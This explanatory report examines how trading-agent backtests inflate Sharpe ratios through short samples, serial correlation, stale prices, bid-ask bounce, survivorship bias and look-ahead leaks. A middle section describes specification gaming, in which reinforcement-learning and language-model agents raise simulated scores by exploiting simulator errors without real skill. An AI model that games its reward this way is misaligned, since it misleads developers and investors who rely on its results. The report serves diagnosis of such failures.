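# Specification failures in trading agents: why high backtest Sharpe ratios mislead

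## Trading agents, backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A trading agent is a learned system that decides which financial assets to hold, how much of each, and when to change those holdings. Before it trades with real money, its developers usually run a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data. They then summarize the simulated returns with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) call it the dominant metric for judging investment skill and describe the inferences people draw from it as "routinely flawed".

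A high Sharpe ratio may mean the agent has found a way to make money. It may also come from a short, lucky record, or from a simulation that included trades nobody could have made.

### Kinds of trading agent

The simplest design joins a forecasting model to a portfolio rule. For example, the model predicts tomorrow's return for each of several hundred stocks, and the rule buys the 10% with the highest forecasts and sells short the 10% with the lowest. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back cheaper.) Training minimises the forecast error. The developers then compare several models in a backtest and keep the one with the best result.

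A reinforcement-learning policy maps the state of the market directly to a position, without a separate forecast. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise a reward, often the simulated profit, so any error in the simulator shapes what the policy learns.

Some language models now read news and prices and issue orders. FinAgent, for example, combines news, prices and price charts to pick stock trades. Other models write candidate strategies, receive the backtest results and revise the strategies. AlphaAgent, for example, writes and prunes code for new trading signals. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies in and around this field. In 80 of them, a system issued tradable actions and the researchers evaluated those actions in a real or simulated market.

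### One backtest, step by step

Take one stock and one day, with invented numbers.

1. Data: the file for Monday holds a closing price of $100.00 and the news up to that hour.
2. Signal: from this the model computes a forecast, a rise of 0.4 percent by Tuesday's close.
3. Position: the portfolio rule turns the forecast into a holding of 100 shares.
4. Assumed fill: nobody sent an order, so the simulator has to supply a price. Here it uses Monday's close, $100.00.
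5. Cost: the developer charges 5 basis points (hundredths of one percent) on the purchase and again on the sale, about $10 in all.
6. Return: Tuesday's close is $100.50. The shares gain $50, which leaves $40 after costs, or 0.40 percent.
7. Score: the simulator repeats this for every trading day and computes the Sharpe ratio of the whole series.

Whoever builds the backtest has to assume a fill price and a trading cost, because the recorded closing prices don't determine either. If the stock opened on Tuesday at $100.40 and the order filled there, the same correct forecast would have earned $10 before costs and nothing after them.

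### Computing the ratio

William Sharpe introduced the ratio in 1966 to compare mutual funds. For a series of daily returns it is

daily Sharpe ratio = (mean return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation

and the usual annual figure is the daily one multiplied by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. The reasoning is short. Over 252 independent days the expected return grows 252-fold. The variance also grows 252-fold, so the standard deviation grows only by √252, about 15.9, and the ratio of the two grows by the same factor. Suppose the strategy above runs for four years and earns, net of costs and the risk-free rate, an average of 0.04 percent a day with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Its daily ratio is 0.04 and its annual ratio about 0.63.

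In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) expects a strategy's true Sharpe ratio to be not much above 0.16 a day, or 2.5 a year. The true ratio is a property of the process that generates the returns, and a backtest only estimates it from one stretch of history. Pav's figure is an expectation, not a measured ceiling, but a backtest that reports an annual ratio of 5 should prompt a check of the simulator before anyone commits money to the strategy.

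### How many years of data it takes

The Sharpe ratio is, up to a scaling factor, the t-statistic of the mean return: the number of standard errors by which the average differs from zero. The t-statistic is the daily ratio times the square root of the number of days. Converting both to years cancels the 252s and gives a rule that anyone can apply in their head:

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

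By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. The strategy with a ratio of 0.63 over four years has a t-statistic of only 1.3. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would take (2 / 0.6)² years, or about eleven, to reach 2.

Even eleven years is optimistic. The t-statistic reaches 2 only on average at that length, so about half of all eleven-year records from such a strategy would still fall short. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives the formula for a test that should succeed more often, and the last column below applies it.

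| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80 percent chance of significance at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 37 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

Noguer i Alonso explains that sampling every minute instead of every day gives a more precise estimate of volatility but not of the average return, whose precision depends on how much calendar time the data cover.

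According to Pav, backtests commonly cover one to ten years. Over that range, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio falls from about 1.0 to 0.3. A strategy with no edge will therefore show an annual ratio above 1 in about one of every six one-year backtests and about one of every forty-four four-year backtests. These figures apply to a single strategy that nobody picked for its result. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is one correction for picking the best of many strategies.

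### Where the approximation fails

Both the √252 rule and the years-of-data rule assume that one day's return carries no information about the next. Lo (2002) showed in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that the equivalent rule for monthly returns, multiplying by √12, holds only in special cases. When good months tend to follow good months and bad months follow bad, annual returns vary more than the rule implies. In Lo's data, ignoring this serial correlation overstated a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65 percent, and correcting for it changed the ranking of the funds.

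Benhamou (2018), in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*, works out the correction for a simple case, in which a fixed fraction ρ of each day's departure from the mean carries over to the next day. The multiplier for a year of q days is then

√( q / [1 + (2ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (1 − (1 − ρ^q) / (q(1 − ρ)))] )

If daily returns have no serial correlation (ρ = 0), the factor for annualizing a daily Sharpe ratio is 15.9. At ρ = 0.1 the correct factor falls to 14.4, so using 15.9 overstates the annual ratio by about a tenth. At ρ = 0.2 it overstates the ratio by 22 percent. It also inflates the t-statistic by nearly the same proportion. When serial correlation is negative, using 15.9 understates both.

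Fat tails, meaning more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce, hardly matter for daily data if the extremes are symmetric. In Pav's formula, a daily ratio of 0.16 and a kurtosis of 10, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, raise the standard error by only about 3 percent. Lopsided, or skewed, returns are a bigger problem. *Minimum track record length*, which *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses as one of its tests, is the shortest record at which an observed ratio differs significantly from zero, and it depends on both skewness and kurtosis. A strategy that earns a little on most days and loses heavily on a few needs a longer record, and no formula can correct for heavy losses that are missing from the record.

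Small samples also make the Sharpe ratio unreliable. Benhamou calculates that twelve monthly returns overstate the ratio by about 8 percent on average, and that an observed monthly ratio of 1 (a high 3.5 in annual terms) has a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 1.79, or 0.7 to 6.2 annually. This imprecision may well be the larger problem. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, a 2026 simulation study of how far strategies fall from their earlier peaks, found that uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio mattered more than the shape of the returns.

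Researchers have partial remedies. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), which tests a group of language-model agents on portfolios of commodity-related funds, resamples blocks of consecutive returns to preserve much of the dependence between neighbouring returns. Learned strategies need a further adjustment because the signal is itself an estimate. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) accounts for the error in that estimate and finds that the ratios generally stay close to the conventional ones, but their standard errors and statistical significance can change substantially.

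### Specification and specification failure

All of this concerns chance, but a Sharpe ratio can be statistically beyond doubt and still describe profits that no one could have earned. The useful vocabulary for that problem comes from research on AI systems.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey from the AI company DeepMind, defines the problem as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue one.

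Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. They attribute the failure to the misspecified task and not to the learning algorithm, which behaved normally.

For a trading agent, the specification is everything that defines a good score: the objective, the data, the simulator and the tests. A specification failure occurs when the agent scores well without producing the result its author wanted. A simulator that fills orders at unobtainable prices corresponds to the faulty physics. The failure is harder to see in a backtest, because anyone watching the robot can tell that it is not walking, while a false profit in a column of returns looks exactly like a real one.

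Econometricians use "specification" to mean the choice of variables and functional form in a statistical model, such as whether a regression of stock returns on company size should also include a squared term. Errors in that choice are independent of the specification failures discussed in this report. For example, a regression with exactly the right variables can still be evaluated in a backtest that leaves out trading costs.

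### What the owner wants and what the score records

| What the owner wants | What the score records |
|---|---|
| Trades at prices available when the order arrives | Returns at whatever prices the simulator used |
| Decisions based only on information available at the time | Decisions based on the data file, including anything in it from later dates |
| Profit after fees, spreads and the agent's own effect on prices | Profit after the costs the developer entered, which may be zero |
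| Profit that a real market could offer | Profit in the simulated market, including any that its errors create |
| Skill | The best result, without the number of attempts behind it |
| A pattern that lasts | A pattern in past data |

The last row includes under-specification, in which training can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

Published work often leaves these matters unstated. Xia and colleagues examined 80 systems. Researchers reported how they separated earlier data from later for 50 of them, trading costs for 47, how orders fill for 47, and the choice of assets, including whether companies that later disappeared were in the sample, for 48. Even a reported cost may be too small. Newer studies seem to report costs more often, with 46 of the 61 in the survey's later batch doing so against 1 of 19 in the earlier one, but Xia and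 colleagues searched and coded the two batches differently and warn against reading much into the gap.

The fourth row of the table relies on no-arbitrage, the condition in financial theory that a portfolio with zero or negative cost cannot offer a chance of gain without a risk of loss. Suppose a simulator trained on a few good years predicts that a $100 stock will be worth either $102 or $105 next year, while a $100 loan costs $101 to repay. An agent can borrow $100, buy the stock, and finish $1 or $4 ahead with no money of its own and no chance of loss. In a real market, traders would make the same trade until the stock's price rose and the profit vanished. In the simulator, the price doesn't respond, so the agent can repeat the trade at any size.

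The no-arbitrage condition is weaker than it may sound. Noguer i Alonso distinguishes it from the claims that prices already reflect all the information in a given set and that no one can profit from a pattern after costs. Stocks may be expected to return more than cash because they are risky, and a strategy that collects this premium does not violate the condition. So a high Sharpe ratio is not in itself evidence of arbitrage.

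These failures can occur even if the agent has no intention of cheating, or no intentions at all. Suppose one candidate strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and an accurate backtest. Another has no edge, but it happens to trade where the simulator's prices are wrong, which adds 1.5 to its backtest ratio. A developer who picks the strategy with the higher backtest ratio will end up with the worthless one. Reinforcement learning selects in the same way, but gradually, by strengthening whatever behavior raised the reward, and a better algorithm will find more of the simulator's errors.

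Noguer i Alonso writes the estimated score of each candidate as its true value plus noise, and points out that choosing the maximum selects for favourable noise as well as real edge. Simulator errors enter the sum in the same way. Luck in one period tends not to repeat in the next, so fresh data usually exposes it, but a simulator error repeats in every period run through the same simulator. A strategy that depends on that error can therefore pass a test on held-out years with its Sharpe ratio intact.

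## Checking for stale prices

The price file itself can introduce this kind of error. A backtest fills orders at recorded prices, but some of these are stale, meaning that they do not yet reflect current information and nobody could have traded at them. If the agent also has newer data, such as the day's move in a broad index, it can predict how the stale price will change and earn a simulated profit when it does.

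Stock index returns tend to be positively correlated from one period to the next. According to *Stale or Sticky Stock Prices* (2006), Lawrence Fisher may have been the first to explain this with stale prices, in 1966. Some of the prices in an index come from trades made before the latest news, so the index reflects part of that news only when those stocks next trade.

### How a recorded price goes stale

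In the simplest case, a price goes stale because nobody trades. A small company's stock last changes hands at 11 a.m., the market falls 2 percent in the afternoon, and the data file gives the 11 a.m. price as the close. *Staleness Factors and Volatility Estimation at High Frequencies* (Kong, Wu and Ye, 2026) uses a standard model in which, at each time step, the recorded price either moves to its up-to-date value or, with some probability, repeats the previous one. Low trading volume makes a repeat more likely, and so does the minimum price step, because a change in value may be too small to move the price by a whole cent. A developer can also add stale prices to a file that had none by filling each gap with the last available value during data cleaning, and the same model covers this case.

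Markets also close at different hours. In the late 1990s the Tokyo exchange closed at 1 a.m. New York time and the New York exchange at 4 p.m., so Japanese closing prices were fifteen hours older than American ones listed under the same date. A model that uses the American return to forecast the next Japanese return will look impressive on this data. But traders can't earn much of the return it forecasts, because Tokyo's opening price will reflect the American news before anyone can buy at the previous close.

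Other prices don't come from trades. An appraiser values an office building once a quarter and relies on the previous valuation. A pricing service computes a value for a bond that has not traded for weeks, and a dealer leaves yesterday's quote on the screen.

Stale prices also distort risk estimates. If two stocks respond to the same news but their recorded prices update at different times, the stocks look less correlated than they are. Kong and colleagues show that this makes estimates of how assets move together too low, and that correcting the bias lowered the risk of their test portfolios on later data.

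### A Sharpe ratio of 11 from a lag

Take an index whose daily returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent. A fund holds the same assets as the index, but its recorded price lags:

fund's recorded return today = ½ × index return today + ½ × index return yesterday

Suppose the fund starts at $100.00 and the index rises 1 percent on Monday, after a flat Friday. The fund's assets are now worth $101.00, but its recorded price is $100.50. The other 50 cents will be added to the recorded price on Tuesday, whatever happens to the index that day.

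A trading rule follows at once. At each close, buy the fund at its recorded price if the index rose that day, short it if the index fell, and close the position a day later. The profit on one trade is

½ × |today's index return| + ½ × (tomorrow's index return, with its sign flipped if the position is short)

The first term is never negative. The average size of a normal variable is about 0.80 standard deviations, so this term averages 0.40 percent a day. The second term averages zero and only adds risk. The rule makes money on three days out of four. Its daily return, the sum of the two terms, has a standard deviation of 0.58 percent, which gives a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.68 and an annual ratio of nearly 11.

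If the order fills one day later, at Tuesday's recorded price, the fund has already recorded its half of Monday's index return. The trade's profit depends only on Tuesday's and Wednesday's index returns, which the sign of Monday's return cannot predict, so the average profit is zero.

A ratio of 11 would make most people suspicious, but milder staleness produces more believable numbers. Suppose a portfolio contains many stocks that all move with the index, and each stock has a 10 percent chance of not trading on any given day. Under the carry-forward model, 90 percent of today's index move appears in the portfolio's recorded return today, 9 percent tomorrow and 0.9 percent the day after. The table shows the results of applying the same buy-or-short rule to such portfolios, before costs.

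| Chance that a stock does not trade on a given day | Annual Sharpe ratio, filled at the recorded close | Filled one day later | Filled two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| 10 percent | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 20 percent | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The annual Sharpe ratio of 1.3, which would look decent for a strategy, comes entirely from stale prices for one stock in ten. In the last row, some of the false profit remains after a one-day delay because some stocks go two or more days without trading.

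### Smoothed returns flatter a fund that nobody trades

The lag also inflates the measured Sharpe ratio of simply holding the fund. The recorded price follows the index in the long run, so the average return is unaffected. But each recorded return is the average of two independent daily returns, which halves the variance. The standard deviation falls from 1 percent to 0.71 percent, and the Sharpe ratio rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A fund with a true ratio of 0.6 would appear to have a ratio of 0.85.

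Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004) set out the general version in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*. They write the recorded return as a weighted sum of the current and earlier true returns, with weights θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that add up to one. The recorded variance is then the true variance times the sum of the squared weights, and

recorded Sharpe ratio = true Sharpe ratio / √(θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

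Equal weights on four periods would double the ratio.

Serial correlation in the fund's returns reveals this error. In the example, each day's recorded return has a correlation of 0.5 with the next. A delay test does not reveal it, since buying a long-term holding one day later changes almost nothing. Measuring returns over longer periods removes most of the error. Over a month of 21 trading days, the smoothing affects only the first and last day, and the Sharpe ratio from monthly returns is about 1 percent too high instead of 41 percent. If the smoothing runs over several months, as it can with appraised property, even a month is too short.

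Lo's correction for serial correlation in hedge fund returns also works here, but it doesn't help with the buy-or-short rule above, whose daily profits are serially uncorrelated. Someone who checked the rule's returns for serial correlation would find none and might wrongly conclude that the prices were sound.

### Bid-ask bounce and the corporate-bond reversal

A related error makes returns appear to reverse. A dealer buys at a lower price, the bid, and sells at a higher one, the ask. Suppose a stock is worth $10.00 throughout, with a bid of $9.95 and an ask of $10.05, and the last trade of each day is equally likely to be at either price. After a close of $9.95, the next close averages $10.00, a gain of 0.5 percent. After a close of $10.05, it averages a loss of the same size. A model trained only on closing prices will therefore learn to buy after a fall, and the simulator will fill its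 orders at $9.95 when a real buyer would have paid $10.05.

This error is worse for corporate bonds than for shares, because the spreads are about ten times as wide and most bonds rarely trade. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026), in *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, cite a count showing that 70 percent of bonds traded on ten business days or fewer in a representative year. They examine 108 published trading signals on American bonds from 2002 to 2024. One is short-term reversal, which means buying the bonds that did worst last month and shorting the ones that did best.

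A noisy price can create a false profit because the backtest uses it twice, to rank the bond and as the price at which it trades. Suppose two bonds are both worth $100 and neither changes in value, but the month-end file shows one at $100.50 and the other at $99.50. The first looks like a recent winner and the second like a recent loser, so the strategy shorts the first and buys the second. If both are recorded correctly at $100 a month later, the short position and the purchase each show a profit of about 0.5 percent. If the noise affected only the ranking, it would put some bonds in the wrong group and pull the measured profit towards zero.

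Dickerson and colleagues break this link by either taking the signal from a price at least one business day before the purchase price, or keeping the month-end signal and measuring the return from the first price available early in the next month. Price errors accounted for more than 90 percent of the profit from the well-known reversal effect, which falls from 0.99 percent a month to 0.09 percent after the correction. Its t-statistic falls from 4.46 to 0.51.

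An earlier version of the same work, *Common pitfalls in the evaluation of corporate bond strategies* (2024), compares the corrected strategy with one built from dealer quotes, which professional investors use and are largely free of bounce. Over twenty years, one dollar invested in the uncorrected strategy grew to $5.07 on paper. It grew to $1.19 with the one-day gap and $1.51 with dealer quotes, and the monthly returns of these two versions had a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the gap removes noise rather than real profit, since a real reversal should have appeared in the quotes too.

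The false profit also faded as the market became more liquid. Dickerson and colleagues estimate that bid-ask noise added an average of 0.67 basis points a day to recorded bond returns in July 2002, but only 0.03 in September 2022. In the most recent part of their data, the uncorrected strategy no longer earns more than the corrected one. An analyst who saw only the two return series might have concluded that a pattern had been profitable until traders exploited it.

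Some bond signals compare a bond's credit spread (its extra yield over government debt) with an estimate of what the spread should be. After the correction, these signals keep roughly half their profit and remain statistically significant.

### When somebody will trade at the stale price

The profits above are false only if nobody would trade at the old price, and American mutual funds used to do so. A fund fills the day's orders at its 4 p.m. net asset value, which is the value of its holdings per share. In the 1990s, funds usually computed this from the last traded price of each holding, so an investor could buy a Japanese fund at 4 p.m. at a value based on stock prices from 1 a.m.

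*The Last Great Arbitrage* (Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues, 2000) explains why a trader can buy a fund, but not a stock, at a stale price. If a trader tries to buy a stock at its last traded price after good news, the sellers ask for more, and the new trade updates the recorded price. An order for fund shares doesn't change their price, because the fund has promised to sell at the computed value. The trader then needs only a signal about the true value. For Japanese stocks, the Nikkei futures contract, which traded in Chicago during American hours, was a very good one.

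The researchers simulated a simple rule on the recorded values of three Japanese funds from 1997 to 1999. The rule bought a fund when the signal implied a gain of more than 0.5 percent the next day and returned to cash when the signal implied a loss. Its annual Sharpe ratios ranged from 5.3 to 10.0, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 for holding the same funds throughout. Across twenty large international funds, with thresholds of 0.5 or 1 percent, the ratios ranged from 4.8 to 18.8. The journal version, *Stale Prices and Strategies for Trading Mutual Funds* (2002), also describes ratios many times those of the underlying funds.

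These figures count only the days on which the rule held its fund. The rule with a ratio of 10.0 held its fund on 34 percent of days. If the days in cash count as zero excess return, its ratio over the whole period is about 5.2, which is still extraordinary. This lower figure is the one to compare with buying and holding.

Traders who bought at stale prices made real profits at the expense of the fund's other investors. Boudoukh and colleagues give the example of an Asian fund with $30 million in assets. Traders see that its holdings will gain 2 percent and invest $7 million at the stale value. If the fund keeps that money in cash overnight, the fund is worth $37.6 million the next day, and everyone's shares have risen by 1.6 percent instead of 2. The traders gain about $113,000, and the original investors have that much less than they would have had without the traders' investment.

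Zitzewitz (2003), in *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, estimates that such trading could earn 35 to 70 percent a year in international funds and 10 to 25 percent in funds that hold small companies or high-yield and convertible bonds. The trading cost long-term investors in international funds 0.56 percent of their money a year in 1998–99 and 1.14 percent in 2001. Most funds still had not brought their prices fully up to date. Zitzewitz found that funds with higher fees and more insiders on their boards did less to protect their investors. A scandal followed over this practice and late trading, in which favoured customers could place orders after the 4 p.m. deadline. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the resulting restitution and fines came to more than $4 billion.

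So a profit from a stale price can be real, but only if a counterparty is obliged to trade at the recorded price. A developer who relies on this exception should be able to name that counterparty and show its rules. Many funds limited investors to one exchange a month or a quarter, though they often did not enforce the limit. In 2000, Fidelity announced a 1 percent fee on international fund shares that investors sold within 30 days. A backtest that left out such rules would have overstated what even this strategy could earn.

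### Running the checks

The first step is to count, for each asset, the days on which the price did not change and the days with no volume. Kong and colleagues measure staleness by the share of zero returns. This measure is crude, since a stock can trade actively and close where it began, but it takes only a minute to compute. The second step is to work out how much of the strategy's profit comes from positions opened on the flagged days. If a tenth of the trades supply most of the profit and nearly all of those have zero volume on the entry day, stale prices very likely explain the result. Missing values should stay missing until both steps are complete, because filling them in hides the days the check is meant to find.

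The next step is to give every price and signal a timestamp in a common time zone, since a date alone is not precise enough. A price's timestamp should be the time it was set, and a signal's should be the time its last input became known. For an international portfolio, the simplest fix is to trade each market at its first price after the signal is complete, even if that means waiting for the next local opening.

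The next check is the delay test, which keeps the signals and the length of each holding period the same, moves both the purchase and the sale later, and recomputes the Sharpe ratio. For a daily strategy, the test can be repeated with trades at the next opening, the next close and the close after that. If an asset trades rarely, the delay should last until the first actual trade after the signal instead of a fixed number of hours. The test also exposes some errors in same-day execution, which come under information from the future.

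The delay has to be longer than the staleness. A fund that updates its property values every quarter can pass a test with a one-day delay even though its profit is false. But if the delay is very long, the signal is out of date by the time the simulator trades. For that reason, Dickerson and colleagues used a delay of one business day in their 2024 version. Longer delays made no material difference, which suggests that one day was enough for month-end bond prices.

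A final check is to sort the assets by trading volume, or by how often their prices stay unchanged, and run the strategy separately on the liquid and illiquid groups. Profits from stale prices should be concentrated among the assets that trade least. Finding this pattern suggests stale prices but doesn't prove them, because real mispricing may also last longer where few people trade. Returns can also be predictable without stale prices. *Stale or Sticky Stock Prices?* finds few stale prices among the largest American companies, yet the returns of portfolios of their shares are still somewhat predictable, largely because of momentum in the market as a whole.

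### Telling a stale price from a short-lived signal

A strategy can fail the delay test even when its profits are real. Some opportunities last only minutes, so a strategy that exploits one will fail at a delay of a day. The mutual-fund trade would have failed too. Boudoukh and colleagues suggest that funds should fill each order at the following day's value, which would have made the delay mandatory and removed most of the profit.

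The result can be hard to interpret, as one study shows. *NYSE Price Correlations Are Abitrageable Over Hours and Predictable Over Years* (Press, 2023) used minute-by-minute prices for 866 stocks. It estimated from 2018 data how each stock moves with the others, then simulated trading from 2019 to 2022. Every hour, the strategy compared each stock's return with the return implied by the other stocks. It bought the 5 percent of stocks that had most underperformed their implied returns, shorted the 5 percent that had most outperformed them, and held them for an hour on average.

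Press defines an hour as 1/8,760 of the year's dollar trading volume, so an average trading day contains about 35 of these hours. Trading in the next hour earned about 99 percent a year. An extra delay of one hour or more cut the profit steeply, and the strategy failed completely at 24 hours, or roughly 70 percent of a trading day.

Ordinary staleness probably doesn't explain the 99 percent. Press never carries an old price forward, and the strategy buys at the average price of an hour that begins after the signal is complete, so no single price both produces the signal and fills the order. Prices that briefly overshoot and then recover would produce the same decline with delay, in which case the signal would be real but short-lived.

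Press charged no trading costs, so it is unclear whether anyone could have earned this money. A 99 percent return spread over more than 8,000 round trips a year is about 1 basis point per trade, while a one-cent spread on a $50 stock is 2 basis points. Press says that a simpler version, which earned 53 percent, would need round-trip costs of about 1 basis point or less, and that its assumption of filling orders at the hour's average price is questionable.

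The most useful way to separate the two cases is to split the profit at the first available price. The first part is the change from the price recorded in the backtest to the first real trade or quote after the signal, and the second part is everything after that. In the lagging fund example, the recorded price is $100.50, but anyone selling the underlying assets would ask for $101.00, so all of the average profit is in the first part. With a short-lived real signal, at least some of the profit is in the second part, and it shrinks gradually as the delay grows from seconds to minutes to hours.

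Quotes are better than trade prices for checking whether a profit depends on stale prices. The developer should simulate purchases at the ask and short sales at the bid, using quotes from a moment after the signal and trading no more shares than each quote offered. A profit that survives this test can be real even if it disappears by the next day. If only daily closing prices are available, a strategy that fails when its trades are delayed by a day remains unproven, because the developer cannot tell whether the profit came from a brief opportunity or from a price at which nobody could have traded.

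Signals that last are easier to judge. Bartram, Grinblatt and Nozawa (2020), in *Book-to-Market, Mispricing, and the Cross-Section of Corporate Bond Returns*, rank bonds by book value relative to market price and measure returns only from trades made at least eight days after the signal. The top fifth still beat the bottom fifth by 3 to 4 percent a year. They also find that the signal weakens as the delay grows, as one would expect if investors slowly correct a mispricing.

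A signal that survives a delay may still earn nothing in a market where waiting is expensive. *The Low Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Dickerson, Nozawa and Robotti, 2024) simulates bond traders who can wait for a narrower spread but may miss the trade. After trading costs, including the cost of delay, even the latest machine-learning strategies did no better than their exposure to the overall bond market would explain, and some did worse.

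## Checking for information from the future

Even when an agent trades at a good price in a backtest, its decision can rely on information that only became available later. Researchers call this error look-ahead. Developers usually guard against it by training the model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. This keeps the test years out of training but doesn't control what the agent can see on each day of the test.

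Suppose an agent is trained on data from 2010 to 2019 and tested on data from 2020. One of its inputs is a stock's average price over five trading days, centred on the current day. On Wednesday, June 10, that average includes Thursday's and Friday's prices. The agent can therefore infer on Wednesday roughly where the stock will end the week, even though all the training data comes before the test data.

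### How later information gets past a date split

The centred average is an error in a feature, an input the developer computes from the raw data. Normalization can introduce another such error. Developers often subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they compute those two numbers from the whole file, the model's inputs for 2016 depend on data up to 2024.

Assumed fill times can also leak future information. A daily file usually has one row per stock and day, with the opening, high, low and closing prices and the volume. If the model reads the whole row and the simulator fills the order at that day's opening price, the agent buys in the morning already knowing the closing price.

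The universe, the list of assets the agent may trade, can also contain information from the future. Many developers download today's index members and run the backtest on their past prices. That list leaves out companies that have since failed, which causes survivorship bias. If 95 of 100 companies gain 10 percent in a year and the other 5 lose 80 percent, the average return is 5.5 percent, but leaving out the five losers raises it to 10 percent. With a standard deviation of 15 percent and cash that pays no interest, the Sharpe ratio of holding everything rises from 0.37 to 0.67.

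A learned strategy can make survivorship bias worse. If the data include only companies that survived, no stock that fell by 80 percent went on to fail, so a reinforcement-learning policy will learn that buying after a collapse is much safer than it was. Companies are also in the S&P 500 today partly because they grew, so a backtest that starts in 2016 with today's members is biased toward companies that did well after that date.

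The remedy is a point-in-time universe, which contains the assets that traded on each date and includes the final losses of those that later disappeared. Such data is expensive, and researchers often use less complete data. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) tests strategies that language models discover, and every 21 trading days restricts them to the 200 stocks with the highest recent trading volume. This stops the agent from choosing stocks that only later became heavily traded. But the 200 come from a fixed current list of 453 companies, and only eight of those leave the market during the test.

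Gencay expects survivorship bias to make active strategies look better than they are, since surviving stocks tend to rise. The direction of the bias is less certain for strategies that sell short, because a short seller would have made money on the bankrupt companies missing from the data.

### Changing one rule at a time

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much several of these errors add to a Sharpe ratio. They begin with a correctly timed backtest. The model ranks the stocks using data up to one day's close, and the simulator buys the top tenth in equal amounts at the next day's open. Trading costs 5 basis points of the amount traded.

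The data cover 439 stocks from the S&P 500 and 186 from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Each year from 2016 to 2024 serves as a test for models trained on earlier data. The six model families are

- a fixed momentum rule, which ranks stocks by their return over the past 20 days
- ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients
- LightGBM, which combines many decision trees
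- a small neural network that also uses data on each stock's closest peers
- an LSTM and a transformer, two neural networks that read a sequence of past days.

Each trained model forecasts returns over either 5 or 20 days. Zhang and colleagues then break one rule at a time and leave everything else as it was:

- Centred windows: rolling statistics extend three days past the decision.
- Same-day open: the model uses the whole day's row, and the simulator fills the order at that day's open.
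- Global normalization: the means and standard deviations come from the full sample.
- Future peers: the choice of each stock's peers uses returns from about six months on either side of the start of the month.
- Same-day close: the model uses the closing price, and the simulator fills the order at that same close.

The table gives the correct Sharpe ratio at the five-day horizon and how much each error adds to it. Each cell gives the American figure first and the Chinese figure second.

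| Model | Correct timing | Centred windows | Same-day open | Global normalization | Future peers | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.41 / 6.29 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Ridge | 0.68 / 0.84 | 19.43 / 21.70 | 21.65 / 26.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.05 / −0.05 | −0.03 / −0.16 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 / 0.93 | 20.11 / 21.78 | 22.83 / 26.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.37 | −0.03 / 0.48 |
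| Peer network | 0.33 / 0.62 | 18.83 / 20.89 | 21.06 / 23.82 | 0.04 / −0.02 | 0.06 / 0.15 | −0.01 / −0.15 |
| LSTM | 0.25 / 0.43 | 4.67 / 10.31 | 4.26 / 7.64 | 0.01 / −0.14 | 0.02 / −0.23 | 0.21 / −0.07 |
| Transformer | −0.20 / −0.01 | 9.19 / 12.40 | 6.09 / 10.79 | 0.38 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.41 / 0.08 |

Centred windows and same-day-open fills inflate the results most. At the 20-day horizon they still add 17 to 22 points for the ridge model, and they inflate that model's result in all nine test years. High trading costs don't reveal these errors. When Zhang and colleagues charge 50 basis points, the correct five-day ridge backtest falls to −2.43 on the American data, while both faulty versions stay above 14.

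The other three errors add about 0.1 or less on average for the four more complex models, although individual entries reach 0.48. A gain of that size would matter to a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6. But some entries are negative by similar amounts, so much of the variation is probably noise from retraining the models.

### Why the effects differ so much

The two large errors, same-day-open fills and centred windows, put part or all of a trade's future return into the model's inputs. Suppose a stock opens on Tuesday at $100.00, closes at $103.00 and opens on Wednesday at $103.20. With same-day-open fills, the simulator buys at $100.00 and values the position at $103.20 a day later. Tuesday's row includes the closing price, so the model's inputs already contain $3.00 of the $3.20 profit. With centred windows, the inputs cover the whole day over which the trade earns its return.

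The leak is diluted in the momentum rule because Tuesday's gain is only one of the twenty days in its 20-day return. The correlation between the 20-day return and Tuesday's return is therefore at most 1/√20, or 0.22, but the leak still adds 5 to 6 points. The ridge model can put most of its weight on the latest day and gains about four times as much. Centred windows don't affect the momentum rule, because its 20-day return has no centred version in the benchmark.

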